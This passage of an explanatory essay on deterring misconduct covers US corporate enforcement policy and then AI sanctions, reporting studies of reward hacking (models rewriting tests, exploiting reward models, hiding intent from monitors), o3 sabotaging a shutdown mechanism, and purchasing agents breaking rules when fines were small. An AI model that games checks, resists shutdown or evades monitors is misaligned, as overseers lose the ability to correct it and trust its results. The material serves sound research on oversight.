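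This relied on companies to investigate their own staff, and the managers in charge may prefer to blame people below them. Yates told prosecutors to compare each company's account with their own findings, in case it played down anyone's role. She also wanted them to pursue individuals from the start, so that employees might testify against their superiors.

Rosenstein narrowed the rule in 2018 to people who were "substantially involved in or responsible for" the crime. He said it was impractical to name everyone who had played a part when a case involved the routine work of many employees over a long period. He also said that prosecutors had not strictly enforced the Yates rule in some cases, because it would have hindered settlements. The years from 2015 to 2018 are therefore a poor test of the rule.

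Lisa Monaco, who held the same post under President Biden, restored the requirement to name everyone in October 2021. The next year she added that companies could lose some or all of their credit if they were slow to produce evidence, according to DLA Piper's *Deputy AG's remarks on corporate criminal enforcement* (2022). The Department of Justice's *Transparency in Criminal Division Enforcement* discusses a pilot scheme on executive pay that the department began in 2023. The scheme moved part of the punishment from shareholders to the people responsible. If a company facing a $50 million fine took back $5 million in bonuses from the wrongdoers, it could keep that money and pay a fine of $45 million.

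### The policy in late 2026

In May 2025, under President Trump, the Department of Justice criticised "overbroad and unchecked" corporate enforcement (Goodwin, 2025). But its Criminal Division's policy that year still defined full cooperation as disclosing all relevant facts about all the individuals involved.

A single policy has covered nearly all federal criminal cases against companies since March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, the department will not prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains and compensate victims.

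Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the terms for companies that narrowly fail to qualify, for instance because they reported in good faith but did not meet every condition. They can normally expect a non-prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department files no charges if the company keeps its promises. They also pay 50% to 75% less than the lowest usual fine.

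The Department of Justice presented this leniency as a way to reach the individuals responsible. Suppose a company discovers that a manager's fraud has earned it $10 million. If it reports the fraud, it gives back the $10 million. If it stays silent and prosecutors find out, it loses the $10 million and pays a $30 million fine. Silence therefore costs

p × $40 million

on average, where p is the chance of discovery, and reporting is cheaper only if p is above 25%.

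This leniency gives companies little financial reason to prevent fraud, because they keep the profits if nobody discovers the fraud and only have to return them if they report it. The policy can deter fraud only if prosecutors then charge the managers whom companies name.

A new National Fraud Enforcement Division handles many of these cases. *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities* (McDonald, 2026) lists corporate misconduct as one of five priorities. The division announced a whistleblower programme in October (Appel, 2026, *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*). Its prosecutors, when deciding whether to charge a company, must give great weight to factors such as whether the fraud involved a government programme, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. They may therefore prioritise cases of inflated Medicare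 bills over cases of false company accounts.

CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reported in November 2026 that observers saw a pattern in which Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, intervened in pending criminal cases against companies. If companies believe that a senior official may intervene on their behalf, they will have less reason to report misconduct.

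### Did more individuals face charges?

The case counts show no lasting rise. Punjab Outlook's *Historically Low Prosecution of White-Collar Crime Continued in FY 2024* gives figures from TRAC, a research group at Syracuse University that collects federal records. White-collar prosecutions peaked at more than 10,000 in fiscal 2011, fell nearly every year until 2021 and then stayed low. Convictions fell from 8,567 in 2011 to 4,292 in 2024. The increase Rosenstein reported in 2018, to more than 6,500 defendants, did not last.

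Cases fell by another 10% in fiscal 2025 as the government moved resources to immigration and drug enforcement, according to Tomaso's *Texas' top 10 white-collar crime cases of 2025* (2026). Prosecutors brought 2,008 cases in the six months to March 2026. At that rate, the year's total would be a little over 4,000, half the number 20 years earlier, according to The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026).

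These totals include many frauds that don't involve large companies, so they can't show how many executives were charged. A narrower count also fell. *Trends in White Collar Crime 2025* (2026), by the consultancy Brattle, found 51 prosecuted financial fraud cases in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 73.

Prosecutions might have fallen even further without the Yates memo, so the decline doesn't prove the memo failed. But a manager who looked at the numbers would have had little reason to think the risk of prosecution had risen.

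### What happened to the managers

Managers who misreport accounts risk more than criminal charges. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions over false accounts between 1978 and 2006. By the end of enforcement, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those had been explicitly fired. Many also lost money through fines, the fall in value of their own shares and restrictions on future employment. Criminal charges and penalties followed for 28%, with prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

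Job loss may therefore deter executives more than prosecution does. If a third of false accounts come to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, and every discovery leads to an enforcement action, the chance of losing the job is about

0.33 × 93% = 31%,

and the chance of criminal charges is about 9%. Both figures are probably too high, since many discoveries never lead to an enforcement action.

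The chief executive in the earlier example came out about $1.3 million ahead on average, before counting the risk of dismissal or prison. With a 31% chance of dismissal, falsifying the accounts is no longer profitable if losing the job would cost the executive more than about $4.3 million in future earnings. Dismissal could easily cost that much at a large company, but perhaps not for an executive close to retirement.

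The study covers only people whom the authorities identified, so it leaves out executives whom investigators couldn't connect to the fraud. Its data also end in 2006. Settlements that spare individual executives have become more common since then, so managers today may face less punishment.

Karpoff and colleagues also found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. This suggests that punishing the organisation can lead it to punish the person, because directors who answer to angry shareholders have a reason to dismiss the manager responsible. The link is weaker where the board is loyal to the chief executive.

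### Second chances for companies

Prosecutors often prefer a deferred prosecution agreement to a trial, because a conviction can destroy a company. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after it was convicted in 2002 over shredding Enron documents, and thousands of people who had never worked on Enron's accounts lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

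Some companies offend again after settling with prosecutors. The Swiss bank UBS signed a non-prosecution agreement over LIBOR in December 2012. In 2015 the Justice Department cancelled it because UBS had since misled clients and colluded with other banks in currency trading. UBS then pleaded guilty over LIBOR and paid another $203 million. The case is an unusually clear failure of specific deterrence, because the second offence involved similar markets and came soon after the settlement.

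Monaco said in 2021 that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That is not the rate at which companies reoffend. If 500 companies had settled in earlier years, and 15 of them were among 100 companies settling this year, 15% of this year's companies would have settled before, but only 3% of the 500 would have settled again this year. Repeat offenders also tend to be large, and a bank with 200,000 employees has more opportunities to break the law than one with 200.

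The figures can't show whether convictions would have worked better, because prosecutors choose which companies to offer a deal. A company that has already promised reforms may be a lower risk from the start. To separate the effect of the deal from the effect of that choice, researchers would need to compare similar companies that were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

In 2022 Monaco made it harder for a company to receive one agreement after another, according to Mondaq's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Announces New Policies on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*. Paul, Weiss notes that under the 2026 policy, similar past misconduct can count against a company however long ago it happened. Both changes make the threat behind an agreement more believable, if prosecutors carry it out.

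### Britain's named managers

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of his or her responsibilities, and regulators must approve the most senior appointments. The rules later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking the rules in his or her area, and they don't have to prove that the manager knew about the breach.

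In the earlier example, a regulator could ask the head of the division what she did to check how one region had suddenly sold so much more. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the idea in 2015, so regulators still have to show that a manager's checks were inadequate.

There is little evidence on whether the regime has reduced misconduct. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, almost all the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

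Penalties have been rare. In 2023 the authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a botched computer upgrade that locked customers out of their accounts. The case shows that regulators can punish a named manager without proving dishonesty, but it did not involve a falsified figure.

### Matching the sanction to the gaming

The case for punishing individuals is strongest when a few well-paid people falsify a figure and leave evidence, as often happens with company accounts. Dismissal, professional bans and the recovery of bonuses penalise the person who made the decision, and usually require less proof than a criminal conviction. Punishing individuals also suits small firms with little to lose, such as the ambulance companies that responded to criminal cases but not to civil suits.

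When hundreds of people each contribute a little to the gaming, penalising the organisation seems more effective than punishing individuals, as the lawsuits over hospital admissions suggest. Wells Fargo instead dismissed junior staff for years while keeping its sales targets. However, fining a company helps only if its managers then change the targets or the controls.

Neither punishing the person nor punishing the organisation works well when the gaming is lawful, such as when an executive cuts research spending to meet a profit target. The company then has to change how it sets executives' pay.

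Fines are a poor way to punish public bodies, but the person in charge can still lose their job, as the chief constable of Greater Manchester Police did over unrecorded crimes. The force later improved, but it was also under special monitoring, so the effect of changing the leader can't be separated from the effect of the monitoring. The inspectors had measured the recording error themselves, so nobody had to prove that the former chief constable had lied.

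## What legal sanction could fall on an AI system rather than on its owner?

A court can order a company to delete an AI system, which stops the deleted copies from doing more harm even if no threat could have influenced them. Deterring the system itself is much harder. Some legal scholars propose letting AI systems control property that a court could take, so that fines would affect them much as they affect companies. This would need registers and laws that don't yet exist, and critics warn that an AI system with something to lose may compete with its owner or resist shutdown.

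### When no person is to blame

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to bill Medicare. The clinic tells the agent to increase revenue, and it does so partly by adding diagnoses that patients don't have. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its measured objective in ways its designers did not intend.

Courts can usually punish a person for a crime involving an AI system. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three models of criminal liability. Under the first, people who deliberately use an AI system to commit a crime are guilty as if they had used an innocent person to do it. Under the second, programmers and users can be liable for a crime they should have foreseen, which would cover a clinic manager who ignored an obvious risk of false diagnoses. Under the third,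 direct liability, the AI system itself would be the offender.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) look for cases in which no person has committed a crime. They imagine a program that buys class materials for Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, which kills some of the students. The programmers and the university took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this, so no person is guilty under existing criminal law.

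There may be no owner to pursue either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that punishing owners is not enough even when they are easy to find. An employer can't watch every employee, so the law also punishes employees for their own crimes. Owners won't be able to review every decision an AI agent makes either, and trying to would cancel much of the saving from using one. This argument is less convincing for false figures than for accidents. A clinic can check a sample of its bills against patients' records, and the threat of liability gives it a reason to.

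### What a threat needs in order to work

A sanction can deter misconduct only if its target still exists when the penalty arrives, has goals the penalty would impede, and knows about the rule. The authorities must also be able to trace the act to that target. A hospital manager normally meets the first three conditions without anyone having to arrange it, but an AI system may fail any of them.

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Computers can run many copies of it at once, each of which can have its own instructions and memory. Suppose the clinic runs 17 copies and a court deletes the one that wrote the false bills. If all 17 pursue the same goal, the other 16 will keep pursuing it and the penalty will have little effect. The court could delete all 17 instead, but if each copy pursues only its own task, that would destroy 16 that did nothing wrong.

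Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the problem. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna can confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving. A sanction therefore has to fall on whatever group of AIs shares a goal, but nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its weights.

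Two agents might also pool their memories and continue as one, or the clinic might update the model and transfer its records to the new version. When companies merge, the new company normally takes on the debts of the old ones, but the law has no similar rule for deciding whether a merged AI system inherits a penalty.

Many AI agents run only until they finish a task, so one that falsified a bill may have stopped existing long before an inspector finds the false bill and anyone tries to punish the agent. A threat to delete the agent would also have little force if it was about to end anyway.

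Some models act to avoid shutdown, but not consistently. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the shutdown instructions used the words "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the models may simply have been reacting to the wording, in which case deletion would be an unreliable threat.

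The penalty must also matter to the system's goals. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. If the clinic's agent aims to maximise the total it bills, a fine on the clinic does not change that total. The threat of a fine could deter the agent if it aims to maximise revenue after fines. The clinic or the developer chooses the agent's objective, so penalising them may be the simplest way to get legal costs included in it.

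Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI crime'*, are more optimistic about deterring AI systems directly. They discuss a trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts. They argue that such a system can't meaningfully be blamed, but a sanction can still deter it because the system counts the sanction against an action when deciding whether to take it. Becker's offender similarly compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. Deterrence depends on the system calculating in this way, and researchers have begun to test whether models respond to threatened fines.

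An AI system can learn about a rule from its training or instructions. But a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so punishing one system doesn't automatically affect others. LIBOR traders could read in a newspaper about the investigations at other banks. Unless other AI systems found the news themselves, someone would have to retrain them or tell them about it, so general deterrence would have to be arranged more deliberately.

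Tracing an act to the AI system responsible may be the hardest problem. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who asks an AI assistant to improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults AIs from several other companies. Three months later, federal agents discover that the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, the rest report that they followed the rules, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection.

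### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own but AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A public register would identify its owners.

An owner would give a secure digital key to an AI manager, which could issue more limited permissions to other AIs. One might be allowed to read patients' records, for example, and another to spend up to $100. Each action would carry a digital signature, so investigators could trace a false bill to the A-corp even if the copy of the AI that wrote it no longer existed. They would not have to decide how many AIs had taken part, because the law would treat anything signed with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act.

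The court would take the penalty from the A-corp's property. Whatever its goal, an AI system needs computing power to run and usually needs money to pay for it. A fine leaves the manager with less of both, so it can achieve less. A manager that foresees this has a reason to prevent false bills, even if it doesn't value obeying the law. It also has a reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goal and to monitor the rest, because the A-corp will pay for their misconduct.

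Some managers will misjudge which AIs to trust. Their A-corps will lose property, and those that can no longer pay for computing power will stop running. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act like single agents with consistent goals, so sanctions could deter them.

But competition removes A-corps that lose money, not necessarily those that break the law. If inspectors catch few false bills, an A-corp that submits them may outgrow an honest one. The proposal makes an AI system about as responsive to penalties as a company, and companies misreport when they expect to go unpunished.

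The penalty also can't exceed what the A-corp owns, unless a court can reach its owner. Suppose an A-corp can gain $30,000 from false bills and has a 20% chance of being caught. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the court can take more than

$30,000 ÷ 0.2 = $150,000.

If the A-corp owns $80,000, including the $30,000, the expected penalty is at most $16,000, so false billing is still profitable. Small ambulance companies had the same advantage over Medicare because they owned little that a civil court could take.

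Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, partly to encourage them to use A-corps. Courts could still hold owners personally liable if they gave an A-corp too little money or used it to hide fraud. Limited liability would not protect owners who ordered misconduct. An owner might also withdraw an A-corp's money as dividends, which would leave the AI manager with less to lose.

Not everyone would choose to register, since a person who wants an AI agent to commit fraud has good reason to keep it anonymous. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to use A-corps, and require businesses to check their credentials. Much of the technology exists, since web browsers already verify websites in a similar way. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise organisations that make decisions through software, although these are not A-corps.

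### Deposits and graded penalties

Leibo and colleagues suggest ensuring more directly that there is money to take, by requiring an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance. This could perhaps be held in escrow, where a third party keeps the money until the agent meets its obligations or a court awards it to a victim. They compare this to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave to use in business. The fund also limited what the owner could lose. In the example above, the deposit and other assets would together have to exceed $150,000. A lower chance of detection would require a larger deposit, which small users might not be able to afford.

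Leibo and colleagues borrow from maritime law to deal with AI systems that have no identifiable owner. A court can seize a ship to satisfy a claim even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. Similarly, it could seize an AI system's funds or "arrest" its software. Neither seizure requires believing that the ship or the software is conscious. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can divide up, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

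They also favour a range of penalties, because communities that share fisheries or irrigation systems tend to manage them better when they can impose both mild and severe penalties. A regulator might first increase monitoring of the clinic's agent, then restrict its access to payment networks and finally revoke its registration. Companies that supply the underlying models could refuse service to an agent without valid registration.

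The obvious way to escape a sanction is to copy the system under a new name, much as a dishonest director closes one company and opens another. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording which system or person created each agent, and putting new agents from a sanctioned creator on probation. Another option is to spread some of the penalty to the agents that supervised the offender or worked alongside it. This gives them a reason to report misconduct, but it may equally give them a reason to hide it. In Atlanta's schools, plenty of staff could have reported cheating, but many feared the consequences.

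### Would an AI with something to lose be safer?

Kolt warns that designing AI agents to value their own money could create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency exists to control. Such an agent might recommend the supplier that pays it a commission. If an agent valued its own freedom, it might resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways to stop an agent that has gone wrong.

Arbel and colleagues can reply that nobody would need to design AIs to want money, because resources help with almost any goal. They also suggest that the AIs inside an A-corp would have less reason to resist the shutdown of a single copy, since the A-corp's property and contracts would survive. They concede that this would not be enough if a copy also sought to preserve itself.

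These replies only partly answer Kolt. If losing property matters enough to deter an AI manager, it also gives the manager a reason to hide assets, alter records or obstruct a court. People respond to penalties this way too, as Carrie Tolstedt did when she obstructed a bank examination. A competent AI system might do it faster and across many copies. The danger would be greatest when a court threatened to dissolve the whole A-corp, since the manager would then have nothing more to lose by resisting.

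A related fear is that an AI system will behave well only until it is powerful enough not to have to. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would make its wealth visible to courts, which could seize it, and that lawful profits would make breaking away less attractive. Other A-corps would also have an interest in stopping one that threatened the legal order they traded under. This safeguard would be weaker if many of them ran copies of the same model, because they might share a fault.

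A-corps might also accumulate so much wealth that people lose control of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could tax them and restrict what they do. That assumes people would keep enough political power to pass such laws.

Kolt's other objection is that AI agents often fail through incompetence. If the clinic's agent adds a false diagnosis because it misread a doctor's notes, a fine won't make it understand the notes any better. The fine might help only if the agent could recognise when it was unsure and pass the case to a person.

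### Changing the law on people instead

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that punishing AI systems would be coherent in theory but is not justified. Abbott and Sarch accepted that the threat of destroying an AI system could make owners and developers more careful, because the owner would lose the income from it. They did not expect punishing one system to deter others, because nobody had designed AI systems to respond to criminal law. Today's models can read about a penalty, which weakens that part of their argument but doesn't show that the penalty would change what the models do.

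They weigh these benefits against large costs. Most crimes require a guilty mind, and courts would need a new way to decide whether an AI system had intended a result. The system would also have to become a legal person before it could be charged. They worry that legal personhood would encourage people to trust AI systems too much, and that a status created only to impose duties would gradually come to include rights.

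They prefer to expand civil liability and modestly change the criminal law that applies to people. For instance, hackers who use an AI system to steal currency might unexpectedly shut down a power grid. A new offence could make them liable for that harm too, because they were already committing a crime. That offence would not cover the clinic if it had acted lawfully and carefully, but civil liability could still make it repay Medicare without treating it as a criminal.

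Arbel and colleagues' best answer is that holding people liable cannot prevent harm that no person could reasonably have prevented. But such harm does not necessarily justify punishing the AI system, because an insurance scheme could compensate the victims and a regulator could withdraw the system without making it a legal person.

Public opinion may still create pressure for punishment. Surveys have found that people want to punish AI systems that cause harm but doubt that punishment would deter the systems. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) calls for research into what would satisfy victims, in case the law falls short of what the public expects. Satisfying victims is a weaker reason for punishment when the offence is a false figure, because the people it harms often never find out.

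### Suspension and deletion

Taking an AI system out of use is a form of incapacitation, so its effect doesn't depend on the system's goals or knowledge of the law. The table compares the main sanctions.

| Sanction | Effect on the AI system | Must it respond to the threat? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking money from an A-corp or a deposit | Less money and computing power | Yes, unless the loss stops it from running | The owner, and the system if the loss impedes its goals |
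| Suspension or loss of registration | Can't operate or make transactions | No, but the authorities must control access | The owner and users |
| Retraining | Different behaviour, if the training works | No | The developer or owner |
| Deletion | Those copies no longer exist | No, but copies elsewhere survive | The owner and users |

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed from users' photos, after accusing the company of misleading users about how it handled them. In 2023 the commission reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years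 and required it to delete images and the algorithms built from them.

Both orders sanctioned the companies. The Everalbum order took away the benefit of data that the company should not have used as it did, and did not depend on any fault in its models. The Rite Aid order comes closer to incapacitating a faulty system, but it could deter only the company and others like it.

Deletion works best when one company holds every copy. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have downloaded them, and an order against the developer won't reach those copies. Even a model under one company's control may be expensive to remove. Kolt notes that shutting down agents in important roles could cause large economic losses. If a widely used model falsifies medical bills, suspending it from billing may be better than deleting it for everyone.

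A developer can also withhold a new model that fails its safety tests. That would work whether or not the model cared about the outcome, and the developer would lose the sales.

A replacement model can have the same fault if its developer trains it the same way, much as a dismissed manager's successor inherits the same targets. A regulator that orders a company to delete a model would therefore also need to test the next one, preferably with testers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays.

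## Do penalties deter AI systems in training or in use?

Penalties during training can make an AI system cheat less if the developer detects enough of the cheating and penalizes it heavily enough. Threatening a finished system is less reliable. In one experiment, several AI agents broke a purchasing rule more often when their instructions mentioned a small fine. In another, a notice that an auditor would review their work reduced cheating in some models but not in others, while a clearer instruction ended it in all of them.

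A penalty during training changes the model's weights, so the penalised behaviour becomes less likely even if the model has no information about the penalty. A threat only gives the model information, which may or may not affect its behaviour, and doesn't change the weights.

### When a hack still pays

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely. A training-time penalty lowers an attempt's score when a monitor, often another AI system, detects misconduct.

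Suppose a hack scores 1 and honest work averages 0.6, because honest attempts often fail. The monitor catches a share d of the hacks and deducts P each time. A hack then averages 1 − d × P, and training still favours it while

d × P < 0.4.

Becker's condition also applies here. With a gain of 0.4 from cheating, the penalty must exceed 0.8 if the monitor catches half of the hacks, or 2 if it catches a fifth.

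Monitors also flag some honest work by mistake, which lowers the average score for honest work. If they flag a share f of honest attempts, training favours the hack while (d − f) × P < 0.4. A monitor that catches 50% of hacks but also flags 30% of honest attempts needs a penalty above 2, the same as a monitor that catches 20% of hacks and flags no honest attempts.

The penalty discourages only the gaming that is detected. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1, the penalty for being caught is also 1, and there are two ways to cheat, one that the monitor catches 90% of the time and one that it catches 10% of the time. The first earns 0.1 on average and the second 0.9, compared with 0.6 for honest work. Training will make the first rarer and the second more common, so detected cheating may fall while total cheating rises. Penalising visible signs of intent to cheat can also lead models to hide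 that intent.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, applied this arithmetic to a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained it on programming puzzles that it could pass by replacing the official test with its own. A correct solution earned 3 points, and code that ran earned another 0.5. With a penalty of 3 and a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack averaged

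3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points.

By the time hacking usually took off, the model could solve about 35% of the puzzles honestly, so an honest attempt averaged

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

Honest work therefore scored higher. But at the start of training the model could solve only about 20% of the puzzles, so on the same assumptions an honest attempt was worth 0.8 points, no more than a hack. This may be why penalties sometimes fail even with an accurate monitor. In *Steering RL Training*, an account of experiments with the same model and loophole, hacking took over in one of three runs with a 90% accurate monitor. If hacks still score above the average attempt after penalties, training reinforces them, even when the monitor catches most.

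Wong and colleagues found that neither light penalties nor monitors that caught few hacks reduced hacking. Under the harshest penalties, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

Easier puzzles also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, hacking took over in every run on the hard puzzles but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. A model that can succeed honestly has less to gain from a hack. The same reasoning applies to the sales targets at Wells Fargo and the 14-day goal at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which many staff could not meet honestly.

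### Penalties, permission and clean data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties with other remedies. Models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. Each model received one file for its answer and another that checked the answer. It could edit both, so rewriting the check earned as much reward as solving the puzzle.

The researchers first trained the models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model that had cheated in about 1.2% of them. These few examples of cheating were enough to lead one model with 7 billion parameters to cheat on 96% of the puzzles after reinforcement learning. The table shows the results of four remedies the researchers tried on that model.

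| Remedy | Cheating | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Deducting 0.25 to 0.75 points for each hack | Below 20%, and lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Forbidding tampering in the instructions | Below 20%, and sooner than with penalties | Fell to zero under strict wording and settled near 40% under milder wording |
| Permitting the hack during training, then withdrawing permission | Almost none after the permission ended | Fell early and partly recovered |
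| Removing the cheating examples before training | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest of the four |

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, is meant to teach the model to cheat only when its instructions allow it.

The penalties worked even though a detected hack still scored between 0.25 and 0.75 points, more than a failed attempt, which scored nothing. A model that could tell which puzzles were too hard for it would therefore have scored best by cheating on those and solving the rest. Penalties of this size should reduce cheating without ending it, and that is roughly what happened.

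The penalties also reduced cheating that they did not target. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the model could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code. As the penalty in the number puzzles increased, the share of passing solutions that relied on this method fell from 38% to 15%. On a second set of problems, it fell from 14% to 3%. So penalising one kind of cheating can sometimes reduce other kinds, although the evidence comes from a single model.

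Two other accounts support penalties but offer weaker support for permission. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, compared penalties and inoculation prompting on a coding task and a medical conversation task. The best methods produced models that performed about as well as those trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking, but results varied between runs. In the coding experiments of *Steering RL Training*, the model hacked 79% of the time without intervention and almost never after training with penalties from a monitor that made no mistakes. Inoculation prompting helped only modestly, and in some runs the model still hacked almost every time after the permission was removed.

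Outside such experiments, developers rarely have a monitor that makes no mistakes. They may not know in advance what to penalise, especially when no program can check the answer. For tasks such as counselling or fiction, they often use a reward model, an AI system trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to exploit one. By the end of training, about 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic".

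To fix this, they kept adding penalties. Every few rounds, a separate AI system examined a sample of responses, looked for patterns that the reward model seemed to score too highly, and wrote a penalty for one of them. The penalised patterns became less common, though the most frequent ones never disappeared. Scores on independent tests of quality were higher with the penalties than without them (3.84 versus 3.39 in counselling, and 60.8 versus 56.0 in fiction).

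The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it on about 15,000 examples of the known exploits. A model trained against the repaired version still gamed it, mostly in new ways. Closing the known loopholes had left the incentive to find others. The same was true after Sarbanes-Oxley, when some companies appear to have moved from accounting tricks to cutting research.

### When hacking spreads to other misconduct

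Reward hacking may do harm beyond producing a misleading score. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings, according to Khalifa and colleagues. *Steering RL Training* reports that Anthropic's researchers also found that both accurate penalties and inoculation prompting reduced this spread to unrelated settings.

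The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the spread in four openly available models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report that the models learned to hack fairly consistently, but other misconduct followed only in some cases. One small model misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test called Frame Colleague, while the largest model behaved better than its baseline in one version of the experiment. In two models, misconduct increased before any reinforcement learning, after the researchers trained them on documents describing the hacks. Penalties may therefore have a second benefit, but its size seems to depend heavily on the model and how its developer trained it.

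### A fine that reduced compliance

Once a model is trained, a company that uses it normally has to rely on instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models, acting as purchasing agents in a simulated company, to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state rule required purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The company had told its agents to keep costs down.

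When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule also saved $2,400, so an agent that considered only cost would break it unless an audit was certain.

Compliance fell in seven models and did not change in the other five. It dropped from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4. Four of the other five drops were 12 percentage points or less, which could easily be chance with at most 25 trials for each figure. The fine reduced compliance more when the instructions only mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation. Under that wording, compliance fell from 93% to 40% in Kimi K2.5 and from 60% to 8% in Grok 4.1 Fast.

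Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the day-care fine in Haifa, and the same two explanations are possible. The fine may have turned an obligation into a price, or it may have shown that the worst penalty was small. A large fine with a likely audit brought Gemini back to 100% under the command wording, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. But the researchers always raised the fine and the likelihood of an audit together, so describing the audit as "unlikely" may have had more effect than the $2,400 fine.

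In further trials with the small fine, a message that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok and from 12% to 80% in Gemini. It made no clear difference to GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model.

Pressure from inside the company could cancel the fine's deterrent effect. When the board had ordered the agents to minimise costs, five models chose a certified supplier at most 4% of the time, however large the fine. With the small fine and the neutral wording, an employee's urgent deadline cut every model's rate to 9% or less. Wells Fargo's branch staff faced a similar conflict between the rules and their targets.

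The agents were at least open about what they did. In 96% of more than 6,700 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its explanation. A company that read those explanations could have caught most of the violations before paying for the toner.

### An auditor's notice and a clearer instruction

The purchasing agents broke a rule but did not falsify a result. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested behavior closer to metric gaming. Models were given 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Each model was instructed to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and was told that the task would count as accepted once every test passed. A program that followed the specification would fail the faulty test, so a model cheated if it edited the tests or changed its program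 to satisfy the faulty one.

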